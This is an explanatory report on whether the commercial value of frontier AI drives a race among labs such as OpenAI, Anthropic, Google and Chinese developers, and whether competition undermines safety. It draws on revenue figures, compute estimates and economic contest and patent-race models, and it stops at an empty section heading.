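# Does the economic value of frontier technology cause a race, and does competition make the race unsafe?

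## What is a technology race, and who is in the AI race?

A technology race is a contest in which each developer, whether a company, government or research group, gains from being earlier or better than its rivals and so moves faster than it would alone. The best-known current example is artificial intelligence (AI), where a few American companies and a larger number of Chinese ones spend heavily to build more capable systems before their rivals do. Many people, including some who run those companies, believe that the companies are hurrying because of the money at stake and that this makes the technology more dangerous.

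### Races, ordinary competition and arms races

Competition is a race when timing has a large effect on the outcome, as it did on 14 February 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had papers for a telephone delivered to the US Patent Office. Bell got the patent, which gave him the right to keep others out of the business for years. Most competition is not a race. Dishwasher makers, for example, improve their machines every year, and a firm that brings out a quieter motor six months after its rival loses some sales and then wins them back.

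An arms race is a different kind of contest, in which states build up weapons against each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Each new German ship reduced the value of the British fleet, so Britain built more, and the race had no set end. Unlike commercial competition, it did not give customers better or cheaper products. The two kinds of contest can overlap when governments treat a commercial technology as a military asset, as they now do with AI, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

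Competition becomes a race only if the reward depends on the order of arrival or on relative position. The developers also have to watch each other, since a firm that knows nothing of its rivals can't try to outrun them. And speed must require sacrifices that they choose to make, such as working overtime, buying chips before prices fall, duplicating a rival's research or cutting testing short. If speed required no sacrifice, every developer would go as fast as it could even without a rival, so competition wouldn't explain its speed.

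In this report, the prize means the private gain that a developer expects from winning. This can differ greatly from the technology's value to society. Jonas Salk's 1955 polio vaccine, for example, was enormously valuable to the public, but it had no patent and Salk made very little money from it.

### Frontier models, compute and capital

The frontier is the most capable technology that exists at a given time. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model becomes good at predicting text, code or images. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability so far, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. There is no agreed threshold for "near", so lists of frontier labs differ on borderline companies.

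In AI, "compute" means computing power, or the arithmetic that chips perform. It can also loosely mean the chips themselves. Training a model takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as many, but it labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative.

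The number of chips needed for this much computation gives a rough idea of its cost. One H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need roughly 16,000 years to train Grok 4. Finishing in 100 days would take about 58,000 H100s running at top speed, and more in practice, because real training runs fall well short of that speed. Assuming $30,000 a chip, the hardware alone would cost about $1.7 billion. A developer can rent the chips instead, but someone still has to invest the capital before the model earns anything. Failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries add to the cost.

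Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. A developer must double its purchases at the same rate to keep its share of the new chips. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Catching up takes far less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total. R1 clearly outscored GPT-4 on a broad set of tests, less than two years after GPT-4's release.

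### Who is racing, and how close they are

The leading developers in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among those three. xAI, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon and Nvidia also build their own large models.

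More companies compete in China. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run the model. The leading American labs mostly keep their models closed.

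In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are usually within "a few months" of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Because Amodei describes 6 to 12 months as a lead that is rarely exceeded, the usual gap with Chinese models could be a good deal smaller.

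The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure, combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in scores can be roughly converted into time. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which put Google about two and a half months behind. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, about four months of ordinary progress above the old record. A single release can therefore open a lead as large as any usual gap between these companies, and the next release can close it.

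The comparable figures for Meta and xAI are older. In April 2026, Epoch AI gave Meta's Muse Spark 155 points, when the best model had just under 158, which put Meta about two months behind. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 matched a score that OpenAI's o3 had reached three months earlier. Both results fit Amodei's "few months", though they are weak evidence about where either company stands in December. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range of plausible values for Muse Spark was about 151 to 164, which is wider than any of the score gaps in this paragraph and the last.

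The size of the gap with China depends more on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison using only tests of hacking and computer security.

| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Period | Gap |
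|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The best Chinese models are now probably three or four months behind the best public American ones in general ability, well within Amodei's ceiling. The gap grows as time passes and shrinks when a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The estimate also depends on how the gap is converted into months. The average gap in early 2026 was four months, but it was also 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at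 a rate of 14 points a year.

These numbers may understate how far behind the followers are. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models that they kept private. The gap can also be much larger on specialised tests. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the general measure at its release, yet it scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models just 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a percentage difference in score does not measure how long the follower will need to catch up, which is what matters in a race.

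### A short timeline

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, at first a nonprofit laboratory. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk launched xAI in 2023.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone converse with a capable model, and which turned a research field into a mass market within months.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek published R1. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, and the news wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks.
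- 12 and 13 September 2026: Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning a deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).
- November 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

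### Three claims in one

The common complaint that AI's value is driving an unsafe race combines three claims: the potential reward is large, the reward makes developers hurry, and hurrying reduces safety. Either of the first two could be true without the next. A large reward might go to whoever builds the most reliable product, which would encourage patience. Developers might also hurry and still test everything properly.

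The prize in a technology race is the money a developer expects to make. Even a world-changing technology can offer a small prize if imitators and customers end up with most of the gains. Evidence against a large prize would include prices falling to the cost of running the models soon after each release, or customers happily switching to free models three months behind the best. Poor profits later on would be weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can race hard for money that never arrives. The beliefs of investors and managers when they committed the money are a better guide.

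It is harder to show that the prize causes the haste, because the people involved have other reasons to hurry. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, and he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI began with no shareholders to enrich. If motives like these set the pace, labs would work about as fast when expected earnings shrank, and a lab would continue at full speed after its closest rival dropped out. Either observation would be evidence against the claim. If a lab slowed down once its lead was safe, or sped up when a competitor caught up, that would support at least the part of the claim about rivalry. Separating the effect of money from the effect of fearing a rival requires cases where one changed and the other did not.

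The claim that competition makes the race unsafe would be weakened if developers under the closest pressure tested their models as thoroughly as developers with a comfortable lead, or if competition itself raised standards. Amodei argues that competition does raise standards. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and by his account those companies then take an interest in the practices. Amodei heads one of the competitors, so he is not a neutral witness, and he concedes in the same essay that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom "is very real". Accident counts alone can't settle the question, because more capable models can do more damage at any speed of development, so we would expect incidents to rise during a race even if haste did no harm. It would be more useful to compare developers whose models are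 about equally capable but who face different amounts of pressure.

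## How much is it worth to be at the frontier of AI?

People discussing what AI is worth often confuse three amounts: the technology's value to society, the revenue and profit developers keep, and the extra income a developer gets from having the best model instead of one a few months older.

Suppose an insurer pays its staff $1,000 to prepare a report on a complicated claim. The best AI model can do the work with $30 of computing, so it saves society $970. But the lab that owns the model can charge at most $200, and so keep at most $170, because the insurer could instead use a free open-weight model that costs $5 to run and makes mistakes that take $195 of staff time to fix. If somebody then publishes a better open-weight model that also costs $5 to run, but whose mistakes take only $20 to fix, the lab can't charge more than $25. That is less than its computing bill, so it earns nothing,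 while society now saves $975 on each report.

Of the three, the extra income from having the best model gives developers the most reason to rush, because they lose it if they arrive late. It is also the hardest to measure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI sales have grown faster than almost anyone forecast. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion of annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) gives about the same total as Todd. Annualised or "run-rate" revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers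 paid over the past twelve months.

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a single month, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. At the end of 2025 it was $9 billion, by the estimate of Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, also show what it spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives these figures:

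| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on computing power that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Its expenses also included $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those donations and staff pay in shares, as the adjusted margin does, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion in the quarter. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it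 paid out during the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

These results are better than investors had reason to expect. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, cites projections in investor documents that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Anthropic made its first operating profit about two years earlier than projected, but didn't make another the next quarter.

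OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Sacra puts Anthropic's run rate in July at $65 billion, which would leave roughly $35 billion of the combined $100 billion for OpenAI. But the two companies may not count revenue the same way. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can report the gross $100 or the net $80. It reports gross, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that this inflates its sales compared with companies that report net. Futurum also expects OpenAI to burn cash for longer.

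Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Two months later they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which put it ahead for the first time (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Counting the shares promised to employees, the closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion, or around 170 years of adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate, so buyers at that price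 must expect profits to grow enormously.

### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that this term means the annual revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year.

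The number is so large because Anthropic counts spending on human labour rather than on software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, quotes the investor Alex Brunicki explaining that if a model can do a job from start to finish, its market is everything employers now pay people to do that job. To make such an estimate, one multiplies the number of workers in each occupation AI might take over by their average pay, then adds up the results. A hundred million office workers at $60,000 each would contribute $6 trillion.

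Turning that estimate into a forecast takes several more steps. Suppose AI could do work that now costs $30 trillion in wages, but competition held its price to a tenth of the wage. The market would then be $3 trillion. A company with a third of it would have $1 trillion of revenue, and at Anthropic's 15% margin it would make $150 billion a year, or 0.5% of the $30 trillion in wages. The estimate also has no date. Brunicki expects professional investors to build their own financial models from contracts and products over the next five years or so, and to focus more on Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. He also thinks that specialised AI models built on cheap open-weight systems could reduce Anthropic's market share.

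Companies have made such claims before. Uber told investors in 2019 that its market was $6 trillion, counting the mileage of all private cars and public transport in the world. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put its market at $28.5 trillion before its IPO in June 2026.

The $30 trillion is closer to a guess at AI's value to society than to a forecast of anyone's income. Even as an estimate of social value, it is too high unless the people AI replaces find equally productive work. Better estimates are scarce. Gertz and Kilcrease note that some lab leaders predict economic growth of 10 to 20% a year, while economists tend to expect much less, because chips, data centres and business habits change slowly. Researchers have begun looking for AI's effect in American productivity figures, but they disagree about what they find.

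### What the biggest spenders are betting

Large technology companies are spending far more on AI than the labs have so far earned. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Capital spending is spending on things that last for years, in this case mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of AI capital spending across all companies from 2026 to 2031, as R&D World reports.

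If everything the four companies bought in 2026 wore out in five years, it would have to bring in $148 billion a year to cover its purchase price, before electricity, staff and interest. Buildings last longer, but chips may not. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that designers release better chips every year or so, which reduces what the old ones can earn.

This spending is good evidence that managers expect a large return from AI. It is weaker evidence that they expect a large return from being first, because much of the capacity would make money whichever lab was ahead. Amazon and Microsoft can rent it to any developer, and Google and Meta can use it to sell advertisements.

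Shareholders became less sure of those returns in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Investors doubted that the spending would pay off and worried about how companies would finance it, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, so doubts about AI's earning power were only part of the reason for the fall.

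The valuation that Anthropic suggested to investors also fell, from nearly $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion in the six weeks before the terms came out on 10 November. Its shares then jumped on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows. That might mean investors trusted the labs more than the companies building for them, but companies also often set a low price before an IPO to attract bids.

### Who else makes money from AI

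Chip makers have taken the largest profits so far. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia made about $73 billion of net profit, 56% of its $130 billion revenue. That margin is about five times the average for large American companies, according to Gertz and Kilcrease. They attribute it to Nvidia's dominance in chip design and a shortage of factories, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. The margin could shrink, because by the end of 2025 other designers had about a third of the AI chip market, and some customers, including Google and Amazon, were designing their own chips.

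The cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, make money from Anthropic in several ways. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). These companies take a fee on each sale, charge Anthropic for computing and own part of Anthropic, while also competing with it. By early November Anthropic had promised about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is eleven years of revenue at October's run rate. Anthropic may not end up spending all of this. Payments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, for example, but either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice. Other contracts have minimum payments that Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the machines.

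The picture is less clear for application firms, which build products on other companies' models. The labs compete with them directly, but some of the labs' products have failed. OpenAI's video app Sora was very popular at first, but its computing cost more than the app could earn. But Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, succeeded on a scale that apparently surprised the company.

Users probably keep a large part of the gain, though it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Fried reports that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter went to Anthropic. They may be getting a bargain, or they may not yet use AI for much.

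### What the best model earns over an older one

The price of any fixed level of ability falls fast. *Neural Network Effects*, a research summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, found that OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024, or about 80% a year, while its models improved. At that time 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading labs were barely covering their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit.

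Gertz and Kilcrease cite research which finds that the average price paid has stayed fairly steady in recent years, because users keep moving to better models at about the old price. A lab with a new model can charge that price, while a lab with last year's model has to discount, so having the best model is still valuable.

Many customers also pay far more than they have to. Gertz and Kilcrease cite an analysis which found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than equivalent closed ones but have only about 30% of the market. If that 30% is a share of use, open-weight models account for about 4% of spending. Closed models are often easier to use, so the price difference overstates what customers pay for ability alone.

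A model that costs more per word can also cost less per job. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and finishes a programming job in one million, so the job costs $10. A rival costs $1 per million tokens, but it makes errors and starts again, so it needs 15 million tokens and the same job costs $15. Rolfes (2026) makes this argument for Anthropic's expensive models in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*.

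Competition still pushes prices down at the frontier. Forkast reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the charge for rereading already processed text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, only about a tenth less than it would have grown without these reductions.

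The best evidence on how much customers move between AI companies comes from Anthropic, whose revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users liking Anthropic's models less than its rivals', at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If weaker models explain the whole slowdown, they cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion in three months, or 8% of its third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic would otherwise have repeated its second-quarter growth of 144%, the cost was about $11 billion, but hardly any company could keep up that rate. A quiet summer may also explain the slowdown, and Mowshowitz mentions problems with how one model handled customers' data.

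Anthropic's sales growth then sped up again. Its run rate rose by about $6 billion between July and the end of September, then by $10 billion in October alone, when Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index. The timing fits the idea that customers follow the best model, although four months of data from one company can't prove it. Many customers are free to switch because they pay by usage and don't have multi-year contracts. But falling slightly behind for a few months didn't ruin Anthropic, which kept growing quickly during that time.

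Any such advantage has to pay off quickly, because rivals and open-weight models are usually only a few months behind. A model that cost $6 billion to develop would need to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to pay for itself in six months, or $2 billion a month to do it in three. Some customers also help rivals catch up. Anthropic says that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers breaking its rules, and some outside experts believe that many of them were using Claude's answers to train rival models.

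The evidence therefore shows most clearly that developers' revenue is large. Their profits are still small, although investors are paying for very large future profits. AI's value to society is probably greater than either, but nobody has measured it well. If Mowshowitz is right about the summer, having one of the best models instead of a slightly weaker one seems to be worth at least about a billion dollars a quarter to Anthropic. That is a lot of money to lose by being late, but a small fraction of what the headline valuations suggest is at stake.

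## Why does a valuable prize make rivals hurry?

Extra effort improves a developer's chance of winning a race, so the return on that effort depends on the winner-loser gap, the difference between what the first developer earns and what a later one earns. Money that a developer would earn whether it won or lost gives it no reason to hurry.

### The contest formula

The simplest model of a race works like a raffle in which firms buy tickets. The economist Gordon Tullock published it in 1980 to study people competing for political favours. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) apply versions of it to AI labs, in models where speed also creates danger.

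Suppose n equal firms compete. The winner earns W and each loser earns L. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending, so if it spends x while its rivals together spend Y, it wins with probability x/(x + Y). Its expected profit is

L + (W − L) · x/(x + Y) − x

The firm gets L in any case, plus some chance of the gap, minus its spending, which it can't recover. It should spend more until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. In calculus terms, this means setting the derivative of expected profit to zero:

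(W − L) · Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Equal firms spend equal amounts, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these and solving for x gives each firm's spending:

x = (W − L)(n − 1)/n²

With two firms, each spends a quarter of the gap:

| Market | Winner's share | Loser's share | Gap | Each firm spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 2.5 |
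| 200 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 5 |

To check the first row, suppose the rival spends 25. A firm that also spends 25 has a 50% chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is 50 minus 25, or 25. Spending 30 would raise its chance to about 55% but reduce its expected profit to 24.5, and spending 20 would reduce its expected profit to 24.4.

Doubling the market doubles spending if the split stays at 55/45. But a market of 200 split this way still produces only a fifth as much spending as a winner-take-all market of 100. Market size also affects whether firms enter. If entry cost 40, two firms splitting a market of 100 by 55/45 would each expect 47.5 before that cost and 7.5 after it, so both would enter and then spend little on competing. If the winner took all 100, each would expect only 25 before the entry cost, so it wouldn't be worthwhile for both to enter.

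Adding rivals reduces each firm's spending but raises the total. With a gap of 100:

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |

Total spending approaches 100, the whole gap, as more firms join. The firms could all expect higher profits if they agreed to spend less. Two firms that spent 1 each instead of 25 would still have equal chances, and each would expect a profit of 49. But either could then raise its spending to 9, win with 90% probability and expect a profit of 81. An agreement to go slowly therefore needs some way to stop the firms from cheating.

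On these numbers, two labs competing for $1.4 billion a quarter, roughly what weaker models may have cost Anthropic over the summer, should each spend $350 million a quarter on getting ahead. That is 2% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, which Anthropic would have to do even without a race. But the labs' research spending makes more sense if they expect a lead to bring in far more than one quarter's extra sales, for instance because customers stay or a small lead grows.

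### Patent races

Around 1980, economists added timing to the raffle model, using patents as their main example. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays for its research at the start, which gives it a constant chance of success in every later year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm with a 10% yearly success rate waits ten years on average. Two such firms working independently wait five years on average for the first success, because their rates add up.

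Suppose the prize is worth 100, firms discount future income by 5% a year, and a firm's yearly success rate is 3% times the square root of what it spends. It then has to spend four times as much to double its rate. Solving Loury's model with these numbers gives:

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 10 years |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 4.8 years |
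| 5 | 7 | 37 | 2.5 years |

Even a lone developer hurries somewhat, because it prefers to have the money sooner. In the second row, rivalry adds to that speed. If one company owned both laboratories, it would spend only 5 on each and wait 7.5 years. The two rivals spend 12 each because each counts a win taken from the other as a gain, which a joint owner would not.

Loury proved that when at least two firms compete, each spends less as more join, but the first success still comes sooner. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz reached the same result in 1980. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, that Tom Lee and Louis Wilde got the opposite result for each firm's spending, also in 1980, by changing one assumption. In their model, firms pay for research year by year until somebody wins, instead of paying at the start as in Loury's. A rival's success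 then ends a firm's costs as well as its chance of winning, so additional rivals make each firm spend more. AI labs have both kinds of cost. The chips they have bought resemble Loury's upfront payment, and salaries and short rental contracts resemble Lee and Wilde's yearly payments.

All these models assume that the winner can keep others out. Appropriability is the economic term for how much of a technology's value its developer keeps rather than loses to imitators and customers. Where it is low, more competition can reduce research. Suppose a new process saves $1 on every unit a factory makes, and the whole industry makes 100 units. A monopolist would gain $100 from inventing it. If four equal firms shared the market and could neither patent nor license the process, each would gain only $25. A $30 research project would be worthwhile for the monopolist but not for any of the four. If the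 project cost $20, all four might do the same research, spending $80 in total on something one firm could have developed for $20.

AI lies between these cases because no lab can patent being at the frontier, but the leading lab can charge more until followers catch up.

### Does the leader or the challenger have more reason to hurry?

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from an old technology and would earn 120 with a new one. If an outsider obtained the new technology instead, the two would compete, and the outsider would earn 50 and the monopolist 30.

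In 1962, Kenneth Arrow compared how much an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an outsider. If no outsider can threaten the monopolist, the new technology raises the monopolist's income by only 20, because the new profit mostly replaces profit it already has. An outsider starting from nothing would gain 50. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it suggests that leaders who face no threat innovate slowly.

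Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the calculation changes if an outsider will get the technology whenever the monopolist doesn't. The monopolist now compares 120 with 30, so the threat of a rival raises the value of winning from 20 to 90. The outsider would still pay at most 50. The monopolist therefore has a reason for preemption, which means acting earlier than it otherwise would, to keep a rival from acting first.

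This result depends on competition destroying some profit. The monopolist alone can earn 120, but the two firms earn only 80 in total when they compete. If the new technology were so good that the old one became worthless, an outsider could earn the full 120 and would pay as much for it as the monopolist would. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised another objection. If firms can sell patents to each other, an outsider that is better at research should win the race and sell the patent to the monopolist.

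Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the firm spending most is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum instead made the date of discovery random, as in Loury's model. A monopolist that expects no discovery soon is still earning its old profits, so it has less reason to hurry. If the invention makes the old technology worthless, the challenger invests more than the monopolist. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, concluded that the monopolist would get the patent less than half the time, and that economists therefore had much less reason to fear lasting monopolies. Gilbert notes that the monopolist can still outspend a challenger, even by more than two to one, when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new.

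Evidence from German companies supports both sides. Gilbert describes two studies by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft, who found that newcomers to an industry invested more in research than established firms, while established firms spent more on licences for other people's technology. The highest bidder for a licence is much more certain to get it than the biggest spender on research is to make a discovery, so licensing is closer to what Gilbert and Newbery had in mind.

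The American photocopier market provides more detailed evidence for the replacement effect. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, made Xerox license more than 5,000 patents to its rivals. Xerox had made every plain-paper copier in use in the early 1970s, but by the mid-1980s its share was about 45%. Timothy Bresnahan found that makers of the older coated-paper copiers mostly moved into fast, expensive machines, although their sales networks would have suited small ones. They chose the segment where new products would take profit from other firms' products rather than their own. However, microprocessors arrived in the same years and probably explain some of the new designs.

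### What happens when one rival falls behind

In Loury's model, a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. No firm can be ahead, so none has a reason to give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let experience improve a firm's chances and found that even a tiny head start can end the race immediately.

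Suppose research would be profitable for one firm alone, but two firms would both lose money if both continued until the end. The firm that started first will also be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. Continuing would still lose the follower money at that point, so it would have to quit. The follower can foresee this and has no way to become the favourite, so it quits at the beginning, even though it might have won by luck.

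A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog, or jump ahead of, the leader. This can happen when research has stages and a lucky follower completes the first stage before the leader. It can also happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader reacts.

Fudenberg and colleagues modeled the second case as a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take one step, take two at more than double the cost, or quit. Say one step costs 4, two cost 9, and the prize is 100. A lone firm with four steps left would take them one at a time, spending 16 over four periods. If two firms are tied with four steps left, both take two steps at a time. They finish in half the time and spend 18 each, so together they spend more than twice as much as the lone firm.

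In this model, a more valuable prize increases speed only when the rivals are close. A firm that is two steps behind gives up, because even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be one step behind and expect no profit. The leader then slows to the cheaper pace, and doubling the prize changes nothing. When the gap is one step, the follower sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, and the leader can't know which. In that case, with three steps left, the leader sprints 78% of the time for a prize of 100 and 90% of the time for a prize of 200.

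In Chris Harris and John Vickers's 1985 model of a similar race, a firm with less accumulated research can still count as the leader if it values the prize more or has cheaper research. Their 1987 model makes progress uncertain, so a follower can catch up, but the leader usually invests more and is more likely to win. But Gilbert also describes simulations in which a leader relies on its existing knowledge and cuts its spending, while the follower works harder to close the gap.

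The AI frontier at the end of 2026 looks more like the close race than the one with a safe leader, since a single release can change the order and labs keep some of their models private. In the patent-race models, these conditions keep followers in the race, and a bigger prize makes everyone speed up. But a patent race ends when one firm wins, while an AI lab that comes second with one model can still sell it and try again with the next, which should make falling behind less discouraging.

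### Moving early to be first

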